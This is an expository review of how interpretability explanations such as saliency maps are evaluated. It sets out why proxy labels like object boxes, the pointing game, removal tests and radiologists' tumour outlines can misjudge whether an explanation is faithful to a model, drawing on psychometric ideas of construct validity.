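# Proxy annotations in the evaluation of interpretability methods: when cheap labels can and cannot show that an explanation is faithful

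## Faithfulness, validity and the labels that stand in for the truth

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. A modern model is a very large numerical function. Training adjusts its internal values until its outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. An interpretability method takes the trained model, usually with one input, and produces something a person can inspect, such as a highlighted region of a photograph or a few words from a text. Some of the demand for such explanations is legal. A US lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender's model scored.

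To check an explanation, researchers would need to compare it with what the model used to reach its output, which they rarely know. They instead compare it with a proxy annotation, a label that stands in for ground truth that is unknown or hard to obtain. A familiar example is the object box. An annotator draws a rectangle around the car in a photograph, and an explanation for the answer "car" counts as good if it highlights pixels inside the rectangle. Scoring explanations this way assumes that the model relied on the car and not on the road underneath.

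### Two kinds of explanation

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of numbers that gives the importance of each pixel or region to the model's output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) computes one by covering random parts of a photograph many times and recording the probability the network gives to a chosen class each time. A pixel's importance is the average probability across the coverings that left it visible. Petsiuk and colleagues applied this method to a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, had also found a cow. The map for "cow" was strongest over the black sheep, and they suggested that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

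A part-based explanation splits a decision into comparisons between pieces. For example, a bird classifier might store small patches of its training photographs, called prototypes. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely some patch matches each prototype and adds up the matches into a score for each species. The explanation lists the matched patches and how much each match adds to the score. It might show that a patch of the new bird's head resembles a patch of a known sparrow's head, and how much of the "sparrow" score comes from that resemblance.

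Both explanations are easy to believe, because a black sheep looks a little like a cow and birdwatchers look at heads. A reader's belief in an explanation does not show what the network did.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to produce its output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, which in practice means how well it matches what they would expect the model to use. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce sensible reasons whether or not the classifier used them. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees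 a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the convincing explanation beside it for the model's real grounds. An absurd unfaithful explanation would do less harm, since the judge would probably ignore it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a third quality, which it calls utility. A thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Every highlight would be false as an account of the model, but people would still make better decisions with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error.

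### Why the ground truth is missing

Nobody knows beforehand what information a trained model uses, because training constrains only the output. A network that detects cows by their outline and one that detects them by the grass will give the same answers on photographs of cows in meadows. A network also has far too many internal values for anyone to tell by inspection what information it uses.

Jacovi and Goldberg drew practical rules from this. People should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct answers about faithfulness. Evaluators should also avoid human gold labels for the task itself, because these record what the model ought to do, and a method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. The sheep photograph, for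 example, contains no cow, so no annotator has drawn a cow box, and a score based on boxes has nothing to compare the "cow" map with.

Taken literally, these rules would forbid most proxy annotations, which seems too strict. A human label can carry information about faithfulness when separate evidence shows that the model relied on what was labelled. Researchers can sometimes arrange this by building the data or the model so that only certain features can matter, which gives them ground truth by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted a graded notion of faithfulness, under which a method can be faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. But their argument does rule out treating a human label as the truth about a model without separate evidence that the model relied on what was labelled.

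### What the labels cost

Proxies are attractive partly because they are cheap. Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015), in *What's the Point*, paid online workers to mark objects in 12,031 photographs and timed them. The first click on an object of a given class took a median of 2.4 seconds. For full outlines, they relied on earlier reports, including the figure of 22 worker-hours per 1,000 outlines for COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. Boxes later became cheaper to draw. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) describes an interface in which annotators click an object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points instead of dragging out a rectangle.

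| Label | Seconds per object | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Point on the first object of a class | 2.4 | Bearman and colleagues, measured |
| Point on each further object of that class | 0.9 | Bearman and colleagues, measured |
| Freehand squiggle | 10.9 | Bearman and colleagues, measured |
| Box, by clicking four extreme points | 7 | *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* |
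| Box, by traditional drawing at the same quality | 34.5 | earlier figure in *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* |
| Full outline | 54 to 79 | earlier figures in Bearman and colleagues |

The apparent time saving depends on which annotation steps are counted. Bearman and colleagues also counted 18.5 seconds per photograph for confirming which of 20 classes were absent. With that included, one point per class took 22.1 seconds per photograph and full outlines took 239.7, more than ten times as long. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) starts with 7 seconds for a box and 79.2 for an outline, then adds to both 28.8 seconds for naming the category and 14.4 for finding the object. The totals are 50.2 and 122.4 seconds, so an outline takes less than two and a half times as long as a box. *Latent Commonality Expectation-Maximisation for Box-supervised Tree Crown Instance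 Segmentation* (2026) still uses old timings of 7 seconds for a box and 54 for an outline to estimate 300 annotator-hours for its own method and 4,311 for a rival that needs outlines.

Cheap labels also contain errors. When Bearman and colleagues asked annotators for one point per class, 7.2% of the points landed on a pixel of another class.

All of these figures measure the effort of locating an object. Most of the researchers who published them wanted to train systems that find and outline objects, and for that purpose the location is the truth they need. An evaluator of explanations needs to know whether the network used the car, and a 79-second outline gives no more information about that than a two-second click, although it records the car's location more accurately.

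### Removal tests

Another approach is to experiment on the model without using annotators. A removal test deletes or restores the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and records how the output changes. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two versions for images. The deletion test blanks out pixels in decreasing order of importance and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones that mattered to the model, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

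DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined counterparts for text. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives to its original answer on input x, and R for the words that the explanation picks out. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the words an explanation picks out makes the model much less confident. A low sufficiency means that the model stays almost as confident when it is given only those words. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a model that rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with probability 0.78, where the explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". On those two words alone the probability is 0.72, so the sufficiency is 0.06, which is a good result.

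ERASER also contains passages that human annotators marked as supporting each answer, so one can score the same explanations for agreement with people and for comprehensiveness. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which govern how much a network draws on each word, with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Attention agreed better with the human markings (0.417 to 0.280, out of a maximum of 1), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 to 0.129). Attention led on agreement and LIME on comprehensiveness in five of the seven datasets, and LIME led on both in the other two. Basu and Chakraborty later measured the correlation between overlap with human markings and their own removal-based score in three language models, and found values smaller than 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, they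 had a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more but could have missed a weaker one.

Removal tests don't measure faithfulness directly, so these results are not decisive evidence against human labels. A photograph with grey holes or a sentence with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data. *F-Fidelity* (2024) points out that the model's predictions on such inputs may be unreliable for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that restoring an oval patch on a plain canvas could lead a classifier to answer "balloon", so they began the insertion test from a blurred picture.

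Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the results depend on the way words are removed. In the movie example, they replaced the other words with words from unrelated texts instead of deleting them. The probability fell to 0.61, and the sufficiency of the same explanation went from 0.06 to 0.17. They also counted how often an explanation's words beat random selections of the same size. In the most extreme case, a small language model judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat random selections 86.4% of the time under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement, so it went from looking faithful to doing worse than chance. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching methods moved the result across their threshold for positive evidence in five.

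*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several repairs. ROAR retrains the model on inputs with the important features already removed. ROAD fills the removed regions with estimated content, because its designers found that the shape of a removed region could itself reveal the class. But retraining means that the evaluator tests a different model from the one whose output needed explaining. Basu and Chakraborty raise a similar objection to F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the model to handle damaged inputs.

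*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that removal-based scores are easy to optimise. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train an explainer explicitly to maximise one such score, the area under the insertion curve. Whether this produces better explanations depends on whether the curve measures faithfulness, and Møller and colleagues call verifying such explanation maps an open research question.

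### Validity: what a score measures

Human labels and removal tests both measure faithfulness indirectly, since nobody can observe it. Psychologists faced the same problem much earlier when they tried to measure anxiety and intelligence. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a given property.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that the question of construct validity arises whenever no available criterion is fully adequate to define the quality of interest. They imagined a researcher checking a test, in which the number of dots a patient counts in a figure supposedly indicates rigidity, against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist had called one patient rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sample of rigidity as straightening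 blotters, so a disagreement between the test and the ratings does not show which is wrong. Similarly, when a human-drawn box and a removal test disagree about a saliency map, neither is automatically the criterion.

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a measure can become better than the criterion first used to justify it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with the human sense of hot and cold, which is a poor instrument. Thermometers then turned out to give more regular results than touch, for instance on melting points, and physicists finally found a theory that connected the expansion of mercury with heat. Support for a measure ultimately comes from a set of laws linking the property to things people can observe, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network.

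They also treated validity as a matter of degree and put bounds on it. Suppose that creativity by definition excludes knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a relevant laboratory puzzle, a tentative lower bound on the relevant share is 36% (0.60 squared). The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

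Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into a procedure. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same property. Agreement between near-identical methods shows only reliability, which is the consistency of a score whatever it measures. Discriminant evidence is weak or no agreement with measures of other properties. To get both, a researcher measures several properties by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske reprinted data from the 1930s in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the association test. The scores mostly reflected the method, so a researcher who had only the peer ratings might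 have wrongly concluded from the 0.74 correlation that courteous children tend to be honest.

The matrix is still in use, and Marsh et al. have extended it. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, applies the discriminant half to algorithms that developers evaluate against stand-in outcomes. The algorithm's average error must be lower for each acceptable stand-in than for a quantity it should not track. In an admissions example, the test established this for gender but not for race. Similarly, a score for explanations could track plausibility, or merely the size of the object, as closely as it tracks faithfulness.

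In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick brought the older types of validity together under construct validity. One threat to validity in this tradition is construct underrepresentation, in which a measure misses part of the property. An object box has this defect whenever the model can use the background as evidence, because scoring against the box gives a saliency map no credit for highlighting the background. Another threat is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the property changes the score. Comprehensiveness has this problem because deleting almost any words hurts a model. Basu and Chakraborty examined the step-by-step reasoning of large models in 120 configurations. In 53 of them, the raw removal score and its comparison with random deletions led to opposite conclusions, and in 49 of those 53 the raw score was the favourable one.

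Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected much of this framework in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Correlations and networks of laws may be evidence for that causal relation, but they are not part of validity itself. Faithfulness does not trivially meet the requirement that the attribute exist. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is not fully specified until an evaluator decides what statement about the model an explanation amounts to.

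The causal view nevertheless helps explain what goes wrong with a localisation score, meaning any measure of how well a saliency map overlaps an annotated region. The score can fall because the map misrepresents what the network used, or because the network used something outside the region and the map shows this correctly. Only the first means that the map is less faithful. The score can work quite well if the network always relies on the object, since the second cause is then absent. But if the network sometimes relies on the background, the score mixes the two causes and can favour the less faithful of two saliency methods.

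### Hidden and manufactured failures

The mixture produces two kinds of wrong verdict. A hidden failure is an unfaithful explanation that passes the proxy test, and a manufactured failure is a faithful explanation that fails it. Petsiuk and colleagues' example of a car on a road shows both. If the network predicted "car" because of the road, a map that highlights the road is faithful but scores badly against the box around the car, which makes it a manufactured failure. A map that highlights the car is a hidden failure, because it scores well despite being unfaithful.

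Hidden failures lead people to trust false accounts of a model, as the judge might, while manufactured failures lead researchers to discard methods that work. The two kinds of error can also cancel out in an average. Suppose that 70 of 100 explanations are faithful, and that the proxy rejects 10 of these and passes 10 of the 30 unfaithful ones. The pass rate is then 70%, the same as the true rate of faithfulness, although 20 of the verdicts are wrong.

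To count the errors, the researcher therefore needs some cases where they know the right answer independently of the proxy. These may come from ground truth by construction, or from a gold subset, a small sample labelled with the trusted measurement that the proxy replaces. Faithfulness comes in degrees, so the researcher also has to choose a cut-off before sorting explanations into the rows below.

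| | Passes the proxy | Fails the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation is faithful** | Correct pass | Manufactured failure |
| **Explanation is unfaithful** | Hidden failure | Correct rejection |

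## Object boxes in the pointing game

The pointing game is a localisation score that depends on a single pixel. An evaluator takes a photograph, names an object in it, computes a saliency map for that object and finds the pixel with the highest value. The map scores a hit if that pixel lies on the object and a miss otherwise. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes it as widely adopted.

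### Rules and baselines

Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare their own method, excitation backpropagation, with older ones. Their method starts from the network's output for a class and works backwards through the layers. At each step it divides a neuron's credit among the neurons feeding into it, in proportion to their activity and the strength of the connection, and ignores negative connections. The credit that reaches a chosen layer forms the map. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which removes a zebra standing next to the elephant from the map.

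For each class of object, the score is:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The final result is the average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The evaluator supplies the correct class name, so a map can score a hit even when the network would have misclassified the photograph. Zhang and colleagues also widened every annotated region by 15 pixels. One rival method produced maps only 7 pixels across in the shorter dimension, so its coarse peaks would have been at a disadvantage without this margin.

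They played the game on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, using object boxes, and on 40,137 from COCO, using object outlines. Many photographs have one large object in the middle, which makes the task trivial, so they added a baseline that always points at the centre of the image and a "difficult" subset. In this subset, the named objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. The table gives their results for GoogLeNet, an image classifier, in per cent.

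| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation mapping | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

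A score of 79.3% on VOC is less than ten points above the centre baseline, which always points to the middle of the image and ignores both the photograph's content and the network. On an older network, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1%, slightly below the baseline. Beating the baseline doesn't show that a map is faithful, because an object detector with no connection to the classifier would also beat it.

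Zhang and colleagues claimed only that the game compares the "spatial selectiveness" of maps, but later researchers used it to judge explanations.

### When the model uses the surroundings

Zhang and colleagues illustrate one failure with a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet. They wrote that the network's attention "falsely focuses" there because the two objects so often appear together. But a network trained on such photographs may well have learned to recognise sinks by their faucets. If so, the map is right and the miss is an error in the scoring. They interpreted a similar map in the opposite way: when their map for "father" concentrated on the child, they took this as a sign that the classifier's understanding of "father" was tied to the presence of a child.

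Suppose a model uses the object in 70 of 100 photographs and the surroundings in the other 30. A perfectly faithful method points at the object 70 times and scores 70%. A method that always marks the object scores 100%, although 30 of its maps are false. The game ranks the less faithful method higher because it counts those 30 false maps as hits and the faithful method's correct maps of the same photographs as misses.

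The example generalises. Let q be the share of photographs in which the model uses the object. Let a be the share of those photographs on which a method's map is faithful, and b the same share for the photographs in which the model uses the surroundings. If every unfaithful map points to the wrong one of the two places, then:

share of faithful maps = q·a + (1 − q)·b

pointing score = q·a + (1 − q)·(1 − b)

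When a method gets better at detecting reliance on the surroundings, its b rises, which raises its faithfulness and lowers its score by the same amount. A lead in the game therefore guarantees a lead in faithfulness only if it is larger than 2(1 − q). If the network uses the object in 70% of photographs (q = 0.7), the lead would have to exceed 60 points. The contrastive method led the runner-up by 10.4 points on the difficult VOC photographs, which would be enough if the network used the object in at least 95% of them, but nobody measured that share.

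Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, make the general objection that the game confounds the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. In their example, people expect a baseball bat classifier to rely on the bat, so the evaluator scores its maps against the bat. But the classifier may have learned that a hitter and a glove usually mean a bat is present. A faithful map would then highlight the hitter and the glove, and the game would count it as a miss.

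Kim and colleagues argue that high test accuracy does not show that a model is using the bat, because datasets often contain spurious correlations that a model can exploit to classify test photographs correctly. They add that finding such models is one of the main reasons for using saliency maps. The game is therefore least reliable on the models for which people most need an explanation.

Kim and colleagues also object to the assumption that a single region matters. A model might rely on the glove when a hitter is present and on the bat otherwise. Two photographs with identical bats could then have different correct explanations, and a box around the bat would be the right standard for only one of them. They went on to test saliency methods on synthetic images for which they knew the model's reasoning.

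### What a single pixel misses

Even as a measure of location, the game ignores everything in the map except its peak. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) shows two maps, one for "zebra" and one for "person", that both score 100% because their peaks fall on the right object. The zebra map has 61.6% of its saliency inside the object's outline, while the person map has 14.7%, with the rest spread over the image. Two other maps, for a horse and a boat, score 0% because their peaks fall just outside the outline, although 64.6% and 52.6% of their saliency is inside.

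Their alternative measures the share of saliency that falls on the object. Write S for the value of the map at each pixel, and D for a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Then:

weighting score = sum of S·D / sum of S

The mask is expanded slightly before scoring, since the edge of an object may also matter to the classifier. *Score-CAM* (2019) had already proposed nearly the same calculation with boxes, called the "energy-based pointing game". The paper reported that more than 60% of the saliency in its own maps fell inside the box.

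Counting all of the saliency can change how methods rank. With ResNet50 on COCO, Raatikainen and Rahtu found that Layer-CAM scored higher than guided backpropagation at pointing (28.8% to 25.9%) but lower on the share of saliency inside the object (20.3% to 24.5%). Both methods compute their maps from gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if a value in the network shifted slightly.

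The share of saliency inside the object is also a flawed measure, because it grows with the size of the object. A uniform map scores 44% on an object that fills 44% of the image. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the share of saliency by the share of the image that the object covers. The paper calls the result "lift", and a uniform map has a lift of 1. In its sample from PASCAL VOC 2012, objects cover 44.4% of the image on average. For an object of that size, lift can't exceed about 2.25 (1 divided by 0.444).

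Their results also show that different localisation scores can rank the same maps in opposite orders. Intersection over union measures how closely the region where a map exceeds half its maximum matches the box. On the VOC photographs, their new method scored higher than the older Grad-CAM++ at pointing (94.7% to 88.2%) but lower on intersection over union (26.1% to 42.8%). A compact map does well at pointing but covers less of a large box than a diffuse map does.

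All these variants describe location better than one pixel does, but a faithful map still scores badly when the network relies on the object's surroundings.

### Grids of photographs

One repair is to replace the object's box with a region that contains both the object and its surroundings. In the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, the evaluator joins several photographs of different classes into one large image and computes a map for one of the classes. A good map puts its credit in the cell that holds the photograph of that class, so nobody has to draw a box around the object. If the network recognises a car by the road under it, a faithful map is no longer penalised for highlighting the road, because the road is in the same cell as the car.

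Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used grids of two by two. The score for a cell is:

L = positive credit inside the cell / positive credit in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The test used only photographs that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence, so that each cell would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

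That selection makes the test more reliable, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer. The network still processes the whole grid and pools its evidence into one score per class, so any cell can affect any score. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dogs of different breeds. The network had classified each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid the features of one dog also affected the score for the other's breed. A map that highlights both dogs may therefore be faithful, yet it loses points. They conclude that in many apparent failures on the grid, the map highlights features that the model might use.

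### Cutting the connections

Rao and colleagues therefore changed the network as well as the image. In their DiFull ("fully disconnected") design, each photograph passes separately through the network's convolutional layers, which detect visual features. Each cell then gets its own copy of the final classifying part, which receives features only from that cell. The other three cells can't influence that copy's score, so any credit a map gives them is known by construction to be wrong. The design also avoids a weakness of removal tests, in which a blanked-out region can still affect the network through its shape and position.

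A second design, DiPart, is closer to an ordinary network. The whole grid passes through the convolutional layers together, and only the final pooling is separate for each cell. Features near a border can reflect parts of a neighbouring photograph, so the guarantee is partial. Most methods scored about the same on both designs.

In both, Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells. This exposes methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not the model could have used it. A method that marked both photographs equally would score only 0.5.

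They computed 2,000 maps per method for each design. They also compared methods at the same depth, because an explanation can cover the whole network or only its last few layers. The popular method Grad-CAM usually explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer, which is easier than tracing the output back to the pixels. Each channel of that layer is a grid recording where some feature occurs. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel by its average gradient and adds up the results.

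| Method | Ordinary grid | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients; Input × Gradient | Poor at the pixels, comparable to Grad-CAM at the last layer | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Good at the last layer, poor at earlier ones | Worse at the last layer than on the ordinary grid |
| Occlusion (slides a patch over the image) | Better at later layers | Good at all layers |
| RISE (covers random parts of the image) | Poor | Poor |

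Grad-CAM's lead over the gradient methods on the ordinary grid mostly disappeared when Rao and colleagues applied all the methods at the last layer, so the usual comparison had partly measured how much of the network each method had to explain.

On the disconnected grid the order changed again. The gradient methods did almost perfectly because the gradient for a disconnected cell is exactly zero. Grad-CAM gave credit to both copies of the repeated class because it averages the gradient over the whole channel, which discards the information about which copy was connected. RISE did badly because its random masks often leave pixels in several cells visible together, so irrelevant pixels share credit with relevant ones.

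Grad-CAM's failure matters more for some networks than for others. In an ordinary classifier that pools evidence from the whole image, both copies would contribute to the score, so a map that highlighted both could be faithful. Rao and colleagues think the failure could matter in practice for models that have learned to rely on one fixed part of the image. For such models, a map that ignores position would be misleading.

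They also found that a simple blur greatly improves some scores. On the ordinary grid with VGG11, a classifier, a wide blur made Integrated Gradients at the input pixels score higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. There is an argument that blurring does more than make a map look better. In networks built from piecewise linear steps, the Input × Gradient values of all the pixels add up to the class score, apart from constant terms. A local sum, in which positive and negative values cancel, therefore estimates how much a neighbourhood contributed. The improvement for Input × Gradient disappeared when they used VGG11 with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network.

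*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to deeper networks and to layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass credit backwards by adjustable rules. One configuration beat every other method on the ordinary grid at all depths. The result depended heavily on how much extra weight the rules gave to positive contributions, and configurations with little extra weight localised poorly. Rao and colleagues also showed that these rules can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Rewriting a network in an equivalent form can give high credit to pixels that have no influence on the output. The family still did nearly perfectly on the disconnected grid, because the standard form of the network doesn't trigger this problem.

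Passing DiFull is therefore necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and Rao and colleagues call the test a coarse sanity check. DiFull also doesn't test what happens inside a cell. If each photograph is put in a disconnected cell for the model that uses the object in 70 photographs and the surroundings in 30, the faithful method now scores 100%, because the surroundings are in the right cell. The method that always marks the object also scores 100% if it marks only the connected copy. The two methods tie because the grid removes the faithful method's 30 manufactured failures but leaves the other method's 30 hidden ones.

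### Localisation as a goal of its own

A box is the right standard for someone who wants a map to find objects. Zhang and colleagues said their ultimate goal was to go beyond explaining a classifier's decision and produce maps useful for localisation, and they used the maps to find the part of a photograph that a phrase in its caption refers to. For that purpose, a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet is wrong, even if the network relied on the faucet.

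The objections apply when a researcher presents a localisation score as evidence of faithfulness, and several recent papers distinguish the two. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) reports insertion and deletion tests under "faithfulness", and the pointing game and its energy-based variant under "localization accuracy". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division in its review of metrics. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes its main experimental result as an improvement in "attribution localization". *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), a paper on medical images, states the distinction in its title.

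The practice is not universal. *SL-CBM* (2026) concerns classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as a striped coat, and then derive the class from them. It evaluates what it calls "locality faithfulness" by measuring how well the maps overlap human outlines where these exist, and otherwise by measuring how the class probability changes when parts of the image are masked. The term therefore covers both agreement with an annotator and an effect on the model.

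Reporting localisation under a separate heading is only a partial safeguard, because researchers may still design a method to do well at it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues are unusually explicit that annotations are a proxy, and they report localisation, removal tests and dependence on the model's learned values separately. Yet they chose their method's settings by its average on three localisation scores. For VOC, this led them to keep only the single strongest pattern in the gradients. On the images they measured, that pattern held 30 to 35% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values). HiResCAM, an older method that keeps the whole gradient, localised less well than the new method but had slightly better average scores on the removal tests, although the difference on insertion could easily be due to chance. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that their setting gives up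 some fidelity to the gradient for a more concentrated map.

To test whether the maps depend on the model, they replaced the learned values in a classifier's final part with random ones, so that it could no longer classify anything, and compared the maps from before and after. On brain scans, LayerCAM's new maps had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals. LayerCAM had been the best of the older methods at pointing to the tumour, but because its maps changed so little, that result is weak evidence that they explain the classifier's decisions.

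## Tumour and lesion outlines drawn by radiologists

A radiologist's outline of a tumour is among the most expensive labels that researchers use to score saliency maps. Qiu (2026) reports in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* that CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, contains reference outlines by two radiologists with 18 and 27 years' experience. Such an outline locates disease far more precisely than an online worker's two-second click on a car. But the outline would be the same whether a classifier used the lesion, the tissue around it or some trace of how the hospital took the image.

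Experts also disagree about the lesion itself. Three other radiologists outlined the CheXlocalize X-rays under the same instructions. Qiu calculated that, where both groups had marked a finding, the second group's outline typically covered only 68% of the area of the first group's. The boxes in ChestX-ray14, an older collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), are rougher. An experienced radiologist reviewed them for *Learning Hierarchical Attention for Weakly-supervised Chest X-Ray Abnormality Localization and Diagnosis* (2021) and found imprecise boxes for several findings and missing boxes for pneumonia. More expert time can correct such errors.

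### Training a classifier for consistent heatmaps

Some researchers try to improve heatmaps (saliency maps shown as coloured overlays) while training the classifier. One approach penalises the network for giving importance to pixels outside an annotated region, which requires annotations for the training images. Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency instead relies on the idea that flipping a scan should also flip its heatmap.

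Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested this method on brain scans. For each image in a training batch, the method computes a Grad-CAM map and applies a random crop and flip to it. It then applies the same crop and flip to the image and computes a second map from the result. Write s(i, j) for the similarity between the transformed map of image i and the map computed from transformed image j. Then:

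consistency loss for image i = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / sum over j of exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

The loss is small when the two maps of the same image resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other images. The constant τ, here 0.5, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Training adds a quarter of this loss to the usual classification loss. Training does not use the tumour outlines, so they remain available for scoring.

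The dataset contained 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with a radiologist's outline of one of three kinds of tumour. Akter and colleagues divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so that they never tested a network on patients from its training data. They trained the same ResNet-50 design with and without the consistency loss.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency loss | Better when |
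|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | higher |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | higher |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Removal of whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

Both localisation scores rose clearly, but the three removal tests gave conflicting results on whether the maps had improved. The changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the variation between patient groups, and Akter and colleagues drew no statistical conclusions from them. Among meningiomas alone, which are tumours that grow from the lining of the brain, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 but insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90.

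The comparison is hard to interpret because the consistency loss changes the network as well as its heatmaps. The new network might rely more on the tumour, and its more concentrated maps could accurately reflect that. Or it might use the same evidence as before and just produce tidier maps. The outline-based scores would rise either way. The removal tests have a similar problem, because they compare two networks that may react differently to damaged images. A network that stays more confident when part of the image is missing gets higher insertion and deletion scores whatever its maps look like, and the table shows both scores rising overall.

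The results for pituitary tumours were the oddest. Both networks classified them with more than 94% accuracy, but the pointing score was 7.1% for ordinary training and 12.7% with the consistency loss. At most about 5% of the saliency fell inside the tumour. Yet the ordinary network's maps for this class had the best deletion and region-removal scores of the three classes (0.07 and 0.91), though the worst insertion score (0.43). Perhaps the network recognised these scans by something outside the tumour and the maps showed this correctly, in which case the low pointing score would wrongly count against the maps. Wallis and Buvat (2022), whom Akter and colleagues cite, give this some support. They found that information outside the tumour was enough to predict its type in this dataset, including the surrounding anatomy and the way someone had selected a representative slice for each patient.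 But the new experiment didn't test whether these networks used such cues.

The study also covered only one dataset, one network design, one saliency method and one random seed. Akter and colleagues didn't measure consistency, the property they had trained for. Their random crops sometimes kept as little as 8% of a slice. The results show that localisation can improve without a clear improvement on removal tests, but they don't establish how often this happens or that consistency training is useless for faithfulness.

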